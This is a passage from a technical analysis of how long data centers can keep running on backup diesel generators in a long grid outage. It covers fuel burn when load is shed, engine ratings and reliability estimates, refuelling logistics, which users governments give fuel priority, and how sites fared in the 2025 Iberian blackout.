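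The engines take a further share. If all six keep running, each is at 31 percent of its rating and burns about 51 gallons an hour, so the fuel lasts 62 hours. If the operator stops four of them and runs two near full load, the remaining pair burns 252 gallons an hour and the fuel lasts 76 hours. The second option gets 14 more hours from the same tanks, but has no spare engine running. The same method gives the other rows here, with fuel use between the data sheet's four loads estimated along a straight line:

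| Share of computing kept | Facility load | Hours if fuel use followed the IT load | Hours with all six engines on | Hours with the fewest engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 MW | 24 | 24 | 24 (six engines) |
| 50% | 6.5 MW | 48 | 40 | 43 (four) |
| 25% | 3.75 MW | 96 | 62 | 76 (two) |
| 10% | 2.1 MW | 240 | below the data sheet's range | 123 (two) |

Cutting the computing to a tenth extends the run time about fivefold. This result depends heavily on the fixed load, which is assumed here and varies with the cooling design. An operator who could also shut down the cooling for empty halls would run longer.

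Shedding load makes the fuel last longer, but the servers get less energy from it in total. At full load they use 240 MWh before the fuel runs out. At a quarter of the load, with two engines, they use about 190 MWh over 76 hours, and at a tenth about 123 MWh over 123 hours. Shedding load suits a service that must stay up in reduced form, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payments. An operator who wants the most computing from the fuel, for example to finish a training run, would do better to keep everything on until the tanks are empty.

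Running only two of the six engines also requires shared conductors and a shared fuel store. In the modular layout that Challa and colleagues describe, each generator feeds its own 2.5 MW of computers. If the operator shuts down three modules out of four, the fourth runs no longer than before on its own tank, and the diesel in the other three tanks can't be used until someone pumps it across. In this layout, the operator would do better to shut down some of the servers in every module so that all the tanks drain more slowly, even though lightly loaded engines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

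## Whether the engines can run for days

Most sites store enough diesel for one to four days, and a well-maintained generator has a better than 90% chance of running that long. If fuel deliveries continue, engine failure becomes a bigger risk than running out of fuel. About one in four well-maintained generators will fail within two weeks. How much computing stops then depends on the spares and on whether anyone can make repairs while the grid is down.

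### What the ratings allow

An engine maker sells a generator with a power rating and with conditions on how long and how hard the owner may run it. The international standard ISO 8528-1 defines three common ratings, which Matuseski, in *Data Center Continuous (DCC) Ratings*, a paper from the engine maker Cummins, compares:

| Rating | Running time | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | up to 200 hours a year | varying, averaging at most 70% of the rating over 24 hours |
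| Prime | no limit | varying, averaging at most 70% of the rating over 24 hours |
| Continuous | no limit | constant, up to 100% of the rating |

Two hundred hours is a little over eight days, so a generator with a standby rating would pass its yearly limit in the second week of a blackout. It would keep running, since the limit is only the amount of use the maker vouches for. Makers can set their own limits. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) gives 500 hours a year for the company's standby generators and adds that they will keep operating beyond that, though they may need servicing and overhauls at different intervals.

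The Uptime Institute's rule for Tier III and IV sites is stricter. Their generators "shall not have a limitation on consecutive hours of operation" while they carry the N load. The institute accepts a letter from the manufacturer as proof, so operators don't have to run an engine for a month to comply, but the rule affects which engines they buy and what size.

Cummins and others sell generators with ratings that meet the rule. In Matuseski's example, four 2,500 kW generators with Cummins's unlimited data center rating can carry a load that would need five with a prime rating. ISO added its own data center rating in 2018, but its definition assumes a reliable utility, so Matuseski argues that it is unsuitable for Tier III and IV. Cummins has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is fair for a long blackout.

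Very light loads also wear an engine. Matuseski's rule of thumb is to stay above 30 percent of maximum power, because cooler exhaust leaves soot unburned, which wears the valves and degrades the turbochargers. Loads of 36 to 39 percent are very common in data centers. In the earlier load-shedding example, a site that cut its computing to a tenth would run each of its six engines at about 18 percent. Running only two of them would avoid this wear and save fuel.

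### What a long run uses up

Standby generators usually run for less than 100 hours a year, according to *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023), a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and the Army Corps of Engineers. Even at 25 years old, an emergency generator may have run for less than a few hundred hours in total, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most*. A two-week blackout adds 336 hours. Neglect that would take years to show up in monthly tests can therefore stop an engine within days. For example, a diesel engine without the right coolant can fail in as little as 250 operating hours, according to Warren Forensics, which investigates equipment failures.

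Large diesel engines typically need new oil and filters about every 250 running hours, or roughly every ten days. A mechanic has to stop the engine to change them, so a site without a spare loses capacity each time. Caterpillar advises customers to plan to service one machine at a time during long outages. If each service takes six hours, a site with twelve generators needs 72 hours of work every ten days and has one fewer spare during that time. It also needs hundreds of liters of oil per engine, along with filters, belts, hoses and injectors that a supplier may not be able to deliver.

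A site that cools by evaporation needs water as well. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 10 MW of heat this way takes about 360,000 liters (95,000 US gallons) a day. That is more than five times the volume of diesel the same site burns. The cooling tower also has to drain some water to keep minerals from building up. Sites with dry coolers don't need this water, but their fans and chillers draw more power in hot weather, so the fuel runs out sooner.

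### The chance that one engine lasts

For reliability, Marqusee and Stringer use three quantities:

- Availability is the chance that the generator is in working order when the outage begins, and not under repair or maintenance. Their default is 99.5 percent.
- Failure to start is the share of attempted starts that fail, 0.94 percent for well-maintained machines.
- Mean time to failure is total running time divided by the number of failures while running. Their default for well-maintained diesel generators is 1,100 hours.

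The mean time to failure of 1,100 hours is an average over a whole fleet, so it does not mean that any engine ran that long without stopping. If 110 engines ran for 10 hours each and one failed, the mean would be the same.

The chance that a generator starts and is still running after *t* hours is then:

chance = availability × (1 − failure to start) × e^(−t ÷ mean time to failure)

For 72 hours, this gives 0.995 × 0.9906 × e^(−72/1,100), or 92 percent. The table also covers the range of mean times to failure that Marqusee and Stringer consider plausible with good maintenance, 800 to 2,400 hours, and a badly maintained fleet in Hong Kong, where the mean was 61 hours and 1.65 percent of starts failed. All the results use an availability of 99.5 percent, which is probably too high for the Hong Kong machines.

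| Length of run | Well maintained (1,100 hours) | Range for good maintenance | Badly maintained (61 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 96% | 96–98% | 66% |
| 72 hours | 92% | 90–96% | 30% |
| Two weeks | 73% | 65–86% | 0.4% |

Maintenance matters far more than anything else in the table. The Hong Kong study followed 147 generators for an average of five years. Marqusee and Stringer consider poor maintenance all too common. Data centers that test their engines every month and have service contracts probably belong in the first column, although none of the datasets covers data centers.

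The 1,100-hour figure combines two fleets. One, from a doctoral thesis supported by the US Navy, had a mean time to failure of 1,662 hours. The other, with a mean of 942 hours, belongs to PowerSecure, a company that runs its generators both during outages and to manage demand on the grid. An earlier NREL analysis, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, estimated that a well-maintained engine had an 80 percent chance of running for two weeks, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 1,600 hours. Emergency generators at US nuclear plants had a mean of only 636 hours, even though their owners have strong reasons to maintain them. Many of those generators are larger than the ones data centers use.

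Ericson and Olis (2019), in *A Comparison of Fuel Choice for Backup Generators*, expect engines that run regularly to be more reliable, because their owners are more likely to maintain them and notice faults. The comparison between the two fleets doesn't support this, since PowerSecure's engines also run when the grid is up and had the shorter mean time to failure. But the fleets differ in other ways, and the difference in mean time to failure is barely outside the statistical uncertainty.

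A designer who uses the wrong statistic can greatly overestimate the engines' reliability. A widely used Army database gives a mean time *between* failures of 31,497 hours for diesel generators, or about three and a half years. That figure counts calendar time, and the engines were off for nearly all of it. Using it in the formula above would give a two-week survival rate of 98 percent instead of 73 percent.

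The calculation's weakest assumption is that an engine is as likely to fail in its three-hundredth hour as in its third. Most of the running time in such records comes from tests and short outages, so few of the engines in them ran for a week or more. Oil consumption, filter clogging and overheating all get worse the longer an engine runs. The two-week figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the staff can service the engines during the outage.

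### The chance that enough engines last

A site with spare generators doesn't need every engine to last. Suppose it has twelve generators on shared conductors, and any ten can carry its full load. If each has a 92.3 percent chance of lasting 72 hours and they fail independently, the chance that all twelve last is 38 percent. The chance that exactly one fails is also 38 percent, and the chance that exactly two fail is 18 percent. At least ten keep running in each case, so the site has a 94 percent chance of carrying its full load for 72 hours.

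| Engines installed (ten needed) | 24 hours | 72 hours | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (N) | 70% | 45% | 4% |
| 11 (N+1) | 94% | 80% | 15% |
| 12 (N+2) | 99% | 94% | 32% |

The usual single spare engine is enough for one day but doubtful for three days, and even two spares would probably not be enough for two weeks without repairs. If the engines are badly maintained, the chance that ten of twelve will run for 72 hours is about 1 in 5,000.

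A site doesn't have to shut down when fewer than ten engines are running. After two weeks, an average of 8.7 of the twelve would still be running, and an operator could keep around 85 percent of the load on by switching off some of the servers. In Challa and colleagues' layout of 40 separate modules, servers would lose power without an operator switching them off. On average, three of the 40 modules would be dark after 72 hours and eleven after two weeks.

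All of this assumes that failed engines are not repaired. In the Army database, repairs took 37 hours on average, including the wait for parts and people. With repairs that fast, each engine would run about 97 percent of the time, and the chance that at least ten of the twelve were running at any moment would stay above 99 percent as long as the fuel, oil and parts lasted. Over two weeks, technicians and spare parts matter more than a second spare engine.

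The 37-hour figure, though, comes from periods when the grid was working. For a multi-day outage, Marqusee and Stringer recommend assuming that a failed generator may stay down until the grid returns. They also note that some emergency support contracts limit the situations in which the contractor's staff will respond and how quickly. In a region-wide blackout, the same few contractors would get calls from hospitals and data centers across the region at once. An operator with its own mechanics and spare parts would be much better able to make repairs.

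### When engines fail together

The figures for twelve engines are still too optimistic, because engines on one site share their fuel, their air and often their controls. In the London outage described earlier, a single error in the control logic kept every generator from starting. Starting batteries, cooling systems and contaminated fuel cause most failures to start, according to Schweiger and Macdonald (2025), *Techno-economic analysis of decarbonized backup power systems using scenario-based stochastic optimization*. Fuel and cooling problems can also stop a running engine, and both can affect a whole row of engines on the same day.

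Hot weather, for example, can affect all the engines at once. A radiator that is adequate at 35°C may not be at 42°C, and engines standing side by side also draw in one another's hot exhaust air. Heat waves strain the grid too, so a blackout is more likely on the days when the engines have the least margin. Smoke or dust would clog all the engines' intake filters at about the same rate.

Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a shared cause stops every generator during a 72-hour run. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody publishes a measured one. With twelve engines, the risk of having fewer than ten running would rise from 6 percent to about 9 percent. Two more spares would cut the risk from independent failures to 0.3 percent, but the total would still be above 3 percent.

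Operators can reduce the shared risk by filling tanks from different deliveries and giving groups of engines separate controls, but they then lose some of the benefit of pooling. NREL's *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* (2021), which compares networked generators with one generator per building, notes that a network has its own weak points, including its connecting cables and its exposure to cyberattack.

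### Long runs in Virginia

In 2026 the US government began to treat data centers' generators as a reserve for the grid. During Winter Storm Fern in January, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders for PJM, Texas and the Carolinas that let grid operators call on backup generators. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that the department had identified more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation at data centers and industrial sites. PJM described the power as a last resort and said midweek that it had asked no data center to switch to its generators. Backup generators ran under similar orders for Florida in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

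The engines came closer to a real test in the summer. PJM forecast a peak of about 162,860 MW for 2 July, and conditions that evening "nearly compelled" it to order backup generators on, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The order extended PJM's authority to do so through 7 July. It covered data centers and other large users, but exempted sites such as hospitals and emergency call centers. According to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026), Digital Realty, a data center operator, did start diesel generators at a site in Ashburn around 3 July, when the temperature there reached 102°F (39°C). It ran them under a PJM program that enrolls customers to cut their demand at peak times.

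These episodes are weak evidence about whether the engines can run for days. A grid operator short of power at the evening peak needs help for only a few hours, and during that time the grid stays up and fuel trucks and mechanics are available as usual.

A longer run followed on 16 and 17 July at a Vantage data center in Sterling, where backup generators ran for almost 24 hours. Williams (2026) reports in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* that the company blamed a power failure. A new federal order for PJM was in force that week, but the company didn't cite it. The failure was probably not on the grid, because the site makes its own electricity from gas turbines and keeps diesel generators as backup, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*, which lists its IT capacity as 96 MW. Vantage had applied to install 40 emergency generators of 2,750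 kW each, according to Virginia DEQ (2026), the state's environmental regulator. They would total 110 MW, which leaves little to spare if the computers are at full load.

By the formula above, one or two of 40 well-maintained engines would fail to start or would stop within a day. Neither Vantage nor the state has published how many engines ran, at what load, or whether any failed, so the run shows little more than that a large site can get through a day on diesel.

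The most informative case is from June 2025, when a substation failed and left Microsoft's data center in Leesburg without grid power for a week. The site ran 62 diesel generators during that time, according to Brockovich (2026), a summary of a state enforcement action by an environmental campaigner. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* also describes a substation fire that summer which forced data centers in the county onto diesel. The formula predicts that nine or ten of 62 engines would fail over seven days without repair. The site apparently kept running, which suggests that it had spares, spare capacity or mechanics, and almost certainly fuel deliveries. But the rest of the region had power, so Microsoft could call on suppliers and contractors who had no other emergency to deal with.

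Runs lasting days are rare. Most Virginia operators reported no more than two minor outages per site in the previous two years, and nearly all lasted between one and five hours, according to Inside Climate News. Operators don't have to tell the state when their generators run, so the public learns of long runs mostly from penalties and neighbors' complaints.

### What air permits allow

Air permits limit how much a site may run its engines, with different rules for emergencies and other use. US emission standards sort diesel engines into numbered Tiers, which are unrelated to the Uptime Institute's Tiers. In Virginia, the dirtier Tier II engines may run only in emergencies and for at most 500 hours, while the cleaner Tier IV engines may also run at other times. About 8,000 of the state's roughly 9,000 generators are Tier II. In Washington State, the Department of Ecology's *Notice of Construction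 Approval Order No. 25AQ-E009*, a permit for a Microsoft site, similarly allows less clean engines because the company may operate them only as emergency engines.

Virginia's rules generally define an emergency as a "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" event, such as a power outage or a natural disaster, according to the local news site Royal Examiner. State officials have proposed also counting outages that a utility schedules at short notice, but a blackout would qualify under either version.

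Five hundred hours is nearly 21 days, longer than most fuel tanks or unrepaired engines would last. The annual limits on a whole site's fuel use and emissions are tighter. At Leesburg, a week of running, or 168 hours per engine, put the site over both sets of limits. Virginia fined Microsoft $2.4 million, and Microsoft agreed not to contest the findings. Virginia's proposal for emergency relief in 2023 would have kept the annual emission limits in place, according to Virginia DEQ.

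Still, a permit is unlikely to stop the engines during a real blackout. When a resident complained about the Vantage generators, the head of the regulator replied that the agency had no authority to stop them in an emergency. At Leesburg, the penalty came more than a year after the engines stopped. An operator would probably risk a fine rather than let the data center lose power.

Permits affect long runs mainly through the equipment they require. Virginia DEQ now expects new generators at data centers, including emergency ones, to have particulate filters and a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides. That system typically sprays a urea solution into the exhaust and uses a few gallons for every hundred gallons of diesel. To run these engines for weeks with the catalytic system working, as regulators intend, operators need deliveries of urea as well as fuel.

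## Refuelling during an outage

After its tanks run low, a data center can keep its generators running only if trucks bring diesel about as fast as the engines burn it. A 10 MW site needs two or three tanker loads a day, which one supplier can manage. A 1 GW site needs about 230 and would compete for them with every other generator owner in the region.

### How many trucks a site needs

A large road tanker carries about 7,500 gallons. At the burn rate used earlier, 0.071 gallons per kWh, a site burns about 1,700 gallons a day for each megawatt of facility load. One tanker load lasts a 10 MW site almost 11 hours and a 1 GW site about six minutes.

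Each truck also occupies a filling point while the driver connects the hoses, waits for staff to check a fuel sample, pumps out the load and drives off. If this takes 90 minutes, one filling point working around the clock can receive 16 loads a day, enough to supply about 70 MW.

| Facility load | Loads per day | One truck every | Filling points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.3 | 10.6 hours | 1 |
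| 100 MW | 23 | 63 minutes | 2 |
| 500 MW | 114 | 13 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 MW (1 GW) | 227 | 6 minutes | 15 |

The last column assumes that trucks arrive exactly on time, day and night. If they delivered only in daylight, a site would need about twice as many filling points.

Companies with a commercial interest have published similar numbers. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives more than 200 trucks every two days for a 500 MW site, which agrees with the table, though the company sells gas-fired backup power and benefits from a high figure. For all of Northern Virginia, where data centers drew 4,140 MW in 2024, Mansfield Energy's *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability* cites a McKinsey estimate of 40 trucks an hour and nearly 7 million gallons a day. The method used here gives 39 trucks an hour.

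Fuel deliveries extend the running time even when the engines burn fuel faster than trucks can bring it. The running time is then the usable fuel divided by the difference between the burn rate and the delivery rate. Suppose a 1 GW site has 48 hours of fuel and four filling points. The engines burn 1.7 million gallons a day and the trucks can bring 480,000, so the tanks last 67 hours instead of 48. Eight filling points would extend that to about 110 hours. Once the tanks were empty, the site with four points could continue at about 280 MW, but its operator would do better to shed load long before then.

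Refuelling takes even longer when each generator has its own tank underneath. One truckload would run a 2 MW generator for 53 hours, which is more than a 48-hour tank can hold. If the tanks are half empty, the driver has to stop at three of them to unload the truck.

The number of trucks a site needs depends on how long each round trip takes. If loading, driving and unloading take four hours in all, a truck with relief drivers can deliver six loads a day, and a 1 GW site needs 38 dedicated trucks. If the nearest fuel terminal has no power and the round trip grows to 12 hours, the same site needs 114. In the United States, a truck driver may normally drive for at most 11 hours in a shift, so the site would need at least twice as many drivers as trucks.

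### What suppliers promise

The weakest arrangement is best effort, in which the supplier accepts the order and delivers when a truck is free. Under a guaranteed contract, the supplier commits to a delivery time and usually owes the customer money if it is late. Crown Oil's *Priority Fuel Contracts* advertises delivery within an agreed time to British customers. Foster Fuels' *Data Centers and Information Companies* advertises guaranteed response and priority agreements to American data centers, and says that many competitors refuse to use the word "guarantee".

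DataVita, which runs a Tier III data center in Lanarkshire, Scotland, signed eight-hour fuel delivery agreements with several suppliers when Britain faced possible winter blackouts, according to Electrical Review's *What steps can data centres take to avoid potential blackouts this winter?*. It also increased its on-site fuel supply from three days to two weeks.

An eight-hour response time suits a site with days of fuel much better than one with the Uptime Institute's minimum of 12 hours. If a tenth of the 12-hour stock is unusable, the operator has less than three hours to recognize that the outage will be long and order fuel. The response time also covers only the first truck unless the contract sets a daily volume. A truck every eight hours is more than enough for a 10 MW site, but a 100 MW site would burn a truckload in about an hour.

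Most supply contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses the supplier when events beyond its control prevent delivery. Even without one, the sales law of nearly every US state excuses a seller if performance has become impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. A flooded terminal or a government order to serve someone else is a much better excuse than a blackout alone, because a company that sells fuel for blackouts expects them to happen. If the seller can still deliver part of the fuel, the law requires it to share the supply among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way, and it may include regular customers who have no contract.

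Rationing diesel in proportion to past purchases would put data centers at a disadvantage, because they buy very little in ordinary years. Five 2 MW generators tested for an hour a month at quarter load burn about 2,800 gallons a year. In a blackout, the same generators at full load would burn six times that amount every day.

A second supplier helps if the first one's trucks break down or its drivers are busy, but both may load at the same terminal. Mansfield Energy's *Powering Data Centers* (2025) advises operators to ask whether a supplier can draw on different pipelines or refineries. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* points out that data centers also cluster, so in a regional blackout dozens of them would need fuel from the same few terminals at once, alongside hospitals and water plants.

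An operator can avoid some of this competition by paying a supplier to hold diesel at a depot in the operator's name. That fuel has already passed through the refinery and the pipeline, and no other customer has a claim to it. The operator still needs a working pump at the depot, a truck and a driver.

Some fuel suppliers rank their customers by need. Certas Energy, a large British distributor, said in its *Coronavirus COVID 19 information update October 2020* (2020) that government instructions would guide which customers it served first in a shortage. It gave emergency services, hospitals, care homes and schools as examples of those customers, but not data centers.

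### The chain behind the truck

A truckload of diesel depends on a series of plants and machines, and several of them stop when the grid does:

| Link | Needs grid power? | What happens in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery | Usually, though many generate part of their own | It may shut down abruptly and take days or weeks to restart |
| Pipeline | Yes, at most pumping stations | The flow slows or stops |
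| Terminal tanks | No | The fuel stays where it is |
| Loading rack, where trucks fill up | Yes, for pumps, meters and controls | Trucks can't load unless the terminal has a generator |
| Truck and driver | No | They can work if the truck has fuel and a dispatcher can reach the driver |
| Unloading at the data center | No | The truck's own pump or the site's generators do the work |

In a regional blackout, the main supply is the fuel already stored at terminals, and little may arrive to replace it. A distant power failure can also disrupt deliveries. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina cut power to pumping stations on the Gulf Coast, which stopped the two main pipelines that carry fuel from there to the East Coast.

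In the first days of an outage, refuelling depends most on the terminals' loading racks, which fill the tanker trucks. A terminal without power can't load trucks, even if its tanks are full. Backup power for a rack takes little fuel. A 500 kW generator, probably enough for a modest rack, would burn about 850 gallons a day, or a ninth of one truckload. Florida requires its terminals to be able to run their racks on alternative power for at least 72 hours. But the law allows them up to 36 hours after a major disaster to get that power working, and a data center with 12 hours of fuel would run out before then.

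Even when a loading rack has power, each bay can fill only 48 trucks a day if a truck takes half an hour to load. Supplying all of Northern Virginia's data centers would take about 20 bays working day and night, in addition to the bays needed for the terminals' ordinary customers. A terminal with 10 million gallons of diesel in its tanks could supply those data centers for about 34 hours.

The fuel supply chain can also fail while the grid is up. Rail Delivery Group's *Planning for and Responding to National Fuel Shortages* (2026), guidance for Britain's train operators, lists refinery breakdowns, sabotage and strikes by tanker drivers as weak points. In autumn 2021, a shortage of truck drivers and panic buying left filling stations in parts of the United Kingdom without fuel for a few weeks.

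Weather may disrupt fuel deliveries more than the loss of power does. Ice or floodwater that brings down power lines can also close roads, preventing trucks from reaching the site even if a contract guarantees delivery.

### The diesel shock of 2026

The war in the Middle East has tested the supply of diesel, but not its delivery during a blackout. In a 17 April note on rising prices, the Uptime Institute suggested ways for operators to burn less diesel when testing generators. Many test weekly, which the institute considers more than necessary. Its consultants recommend testing monthly, or at least quarterly, and it preferred short quarterly runs until prices settled, if the engine maker agreed. It also suggested combining the yearly maintenance run with a test, or counting a real outage as a test.

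Testing generators less often saves little fuel. For the five 2 MW generators above, switching from weekly to monthly tests saves about 9,300 gallons a year, worth about $50,000 at December's retail price. Switching to quarterly tests saves about 1,900 gallons more, but a flat starting battery could then go unnoticed for up to three months. Poor maintenance makes an engine much less likely to last through a long outage, so quarterly testing is a poor choice for a site that expects to need its engines.

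The institute also suggested hydrogenated vegetable oil to operators. In Europe it cost about 10 percent more than diesel shortly before the war, but by April it could be cheaper than diesel if bought at the right time. American suppliers call a similar product renewable diesel, and Mansfield Energy recommends blending it with ordinary diesel when supply is tight, according to OPIS's *Data Center Expansion Increases Demand for Diesel Fuel*.

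Diesel prices kept rising after April. Xinhua's *U.S. distillate fuel oil inventories fall as prices surge* (2026) reports that by late August American drivers were paying $5.62 a gallon, up from about $3.70 a year earlier, and that national distillate stocks were the lowest for any August week since records began in 1982. Refineries were running at 97 percent of capacity, so they could make very little more. The price reached a record in September, which Axios' *Energy Department hikes 2027 diesel price outlook* attributes to the loss of Middle Eastern supplies and to Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian refineries.

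Governments responded mainly by releasing oil. In early October the G7, a group of large advanced economies, committed to release 100 million barrels at once and to stagger refinery maintenance so that plants did not close at the same time (Hislop, 2026, *G7 acts as global diesel shortage strains refineries*). *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) describes the International Energy Agency hurrying to complete a record release of 400 million barrels, while a federal watchdog warned that the US reserve was aging and shrinking.

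Supply has since improved. By the first weekend of December the average US diesel price had dropped below $5.50, a dollar under the September record, according to Marketplace's *Why diesel prices are finally coming down from a historical high* (2026). More crude oil was leaving the Persian Gulf, some of the damaged refineries had restarted, and a warm start to the winter had held down demand for heating oil, which is nearly the same product as diesel. One analyst cautioned that a single big winter storm could reverse this, and such a storm is also a likely cause of a blackout.

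Fuel prices are a minor problem for a data center. Filling the 10 MW site's tanks, which hold 34,000 gallons in total, cost about $126,000 at the retail price of August 2025 and $191,000 a year later. Those prices include road taxes, from which generator fuel is usually exempt. An operator can afford the extra $65,000 far more easily than a blackout that starts when its tanks are low.

### Who governments put first

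The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Summary of response tools in the National Emergency Plan for Fuel* lists the measures the British government would use first to keep fuel moving in a severe fuel shortage. The government can call on a reserve fleet of tankers and on military drivers, relax the limits on drivers' hours, and let oil companies plan deliveries together without breaking competition law. These measures address a lack of trucks and drivers, but none of them restores power to a fuel terminal.

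If that fails, ministers can use emergency powers to direct bulk fuel to critical services such as emergency services, utilities and public transport. According to Rail Delivery Group, fuel would go first to the tankers that supply the emergency services, then to the emergency services themselves and to filling stations reserved for priority users. Priority customers with their own bulk tanks would come next, and officials would decide at the time how much each received. The minister may also order suppliers to "disregard or fall short in fulfilling contractual obligations" to everyone else. Suppliers could therefore lawfully deliver nothing to a data center that is not on the priority list, even if it has a guaranteed contract.

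It is unclear whether data centers are on the priority list, since the full plan is not public. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in 2024, alongside water and energy, according to the UK government's *Data centres*, but that status does not by itself give them priority for diesel. Officials had discussed allocating fuel to data center generators during an earlier energy crisis, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK government could ration diesel supplies to keep data centers up*. An operator that did receive priority fuel could use it only for essential work, and misuse may be a crime. Keeping hospital records available would presumably qualify as essential, but an AI training run probably would not.

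The United States has relied more on the market than on a national queue for fuel. The president can make suppliers fill some orders before others, and some states can set aside part of the fuel supply for emergency use. On 21 October 2026, the administration instead offered to lend companies up to 315,000 barrels from a Northeast reserve of about 1 million barrels of heating oil, according to *Trump Admin to Tap Emergency Heating Oil Reserve* (Rainey, 2026). The borrowers must return the fuel with a premium. The loan puts more fuel on the market without reserving any for hospitals or data centers, and Northern Virginia's data centers alone would burn the full amount in less than two days.

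The January orders on backup generators threatened to raise fuel prices further, according to Bloomberg's *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power* (2026). An operator that ran its generators to support the grid and then lost grid power would start the outage with less fuel.

Most data centers store enough fuel for one to four days. Bolton Council's *Business continuity management for fuel shortages guidance for organisations* states that most organizations will get no priority fuel under Britain's plan for shortages. Even the emergency services, which are among the first to get fuel, are supposed to plan for up to ten days without deliveries, according to Rail Delivery Group.

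## Checking the estimate: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. Most large data centers there appear to have run on generators until the grid came back, which took from under an hour to almost a day depending on the place. At least one large data center lost part of its power when its generators broke down, and some small ones ran short of fuel. The blackout is a good test of the estimate for the first half day, but not of how long full tanks last, because most large sites had more fuel than they needed.

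### When the power came back

An overvoltage in southern Spain tripped power stations, and the loss of generation spread until the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid. *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the grid coordination organization TSCNET, describes a total blackout in Spain and Portugal and short disturbances in a small area of southwestern France. The Balearic Islands kept their power.

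Operators can't reconnect a whole country at once, because generation and demand have to match at every moment. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, took power from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power. It used these to build several islands of working grid, added gas-fired stations and customers in steps, and joined the islands as they became stable. The Spanish government's report on the blackout, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, distinguishes between when a substation is live again and when customers get power from it. In between, the operator decides how much load the substation may carry and the distributor connects customers in blocks, so a data center next to a live substation could still have had to wait for power.

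The main steps, in Spanish time, were:

| Step | Time | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First Spanish customers reconnected (31 MW, near the French border) | 13:07 | 34 minutes |
| About half of Spanish demand back | 22:30 to 23:32 | 10 to 11 hours |
| Portuguese transmission grid complete | 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| All Spanish transmission substations live, 87% of demand back | 04:00 | 15 hours 27 minutes |
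| 99.95% of Spanish demand back | 07:00 | 18 hours 27 minutes |
| One distributor's last customers in Madrid | 12:15 | 23 hours 42 minutes |

The time for Portugal comes from Balkan Green Energy News, and the time for the Spanish substations comes from Red Eléctrica (2025). Primicias' *Apagón en España* (2025) reports the 87 percent figure. The rest come from La Moncloa.

The durations usually given for the blackout, 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain, are the times until the last transmission substation had power again. Other published figures, from 10 to 23 hours, measure different things. The Internet Society gives up to ten hours for homes and businesses, which matches the places where power returned that evening. emergenCITY, a research center whose members studied the blackout, gives about 23 hours, which is close to when the last distributors finished restoring power.

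Reports conflict on when power returned to Madrid. According to La Moncloa, the city's supply was fully restored at 00:30. But Primicias reports that the Madrid region had only "more than 80%" of its supply at about 02:00, and MiraCorredor's *Madrid activa medidas excepcionales mientras avanza la recuperación del suministro eléctrico* reports that only 75 of the region's 179 municipalities had power late on 28 April. Some of the conflict may arise because the reports cover different areas, the city and the wider region. But one distributor finished restoring power in Madrid nearly 12 hours after the government's time, so 00:30 can't be right for every customer.

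### Which sites kept running

Spain had about 156 operating data centers and Portugal 41, according to BeBeez's *How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?* (2025), reprinted from the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics. Equinix, one of the largest companies renting out data center space, said all its sites in both countries were "fully operational" throughout. Iron Mountain, Nabiax, Data4, Global Switch and Nixval also reported no loss of service in Spain, as did Start Campus in Portugal. Posts by NTT staff described a smooth switch to generators in Madrid. UpCloud (2025), a cloud provider, ran its Madrid site on generators without interrupting service to customers, though some of its outside network links dropped briefly when other companies' equipment restarted.

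These reports come from the companies themselves, and an operator whose site lost power had good reason not to disclose it. They also come from only a handful of operators, so they can't cover all 197 sites. By the formula used earlier, about one well-maintained engine in 40 fails to start or stops within 12 hours, so if the 197 sites had five engines each, about 25 engines would have failed. Customers would have noticed almost none of these failures because of spare engines and light loads.

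M247's *Spain* (2025) is more useful because it recorded one success and one failure as they happened. It is the status log of a hosting company with equipment in other companies' buildings. At 20:57, staff at its Barcelona data center reported at least 37 hours of fuel left. The generators had been running for more than eight hours, so the site must have started with about 45 hours of fuel at that day's load, well within the 24 to 96 hours that most published figures give.

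M247's Madrid site was in a "major outage" by 18:03. According to a later update, a generator had failed under load, and staff had dealt with the fault but were still trying to restore enough power for minimum service. The generator had started, then failed within about five and a half hours of the blackout.

### A generator failure visible in the world's routing data

Independent evidence comes from a peer-reviewed study by Oliver Hohlfeld of the University of Kassel and colleagues, published in April 2026. Three of the five researchers work for DE-CIX, a company that runs Internet exchanges. The team combined four kinds of data:

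- traffic at four of the largest Internet exchanges on the peninsula
- scans that probe Internet addresses to see which ones answer
- the routing updates that networks send one another, recorded at monitoring points around the world
- reports from PSKReporter, a website that logs amateur radio signals

The radio data helped because a radio operator needs electricity to transmit but doesn't necessarily need the Internet. A signal from a town therefore suggests that power is back there, even if its networks are still down. Some operators returned to the air before the network measurements showed a broad recovery.

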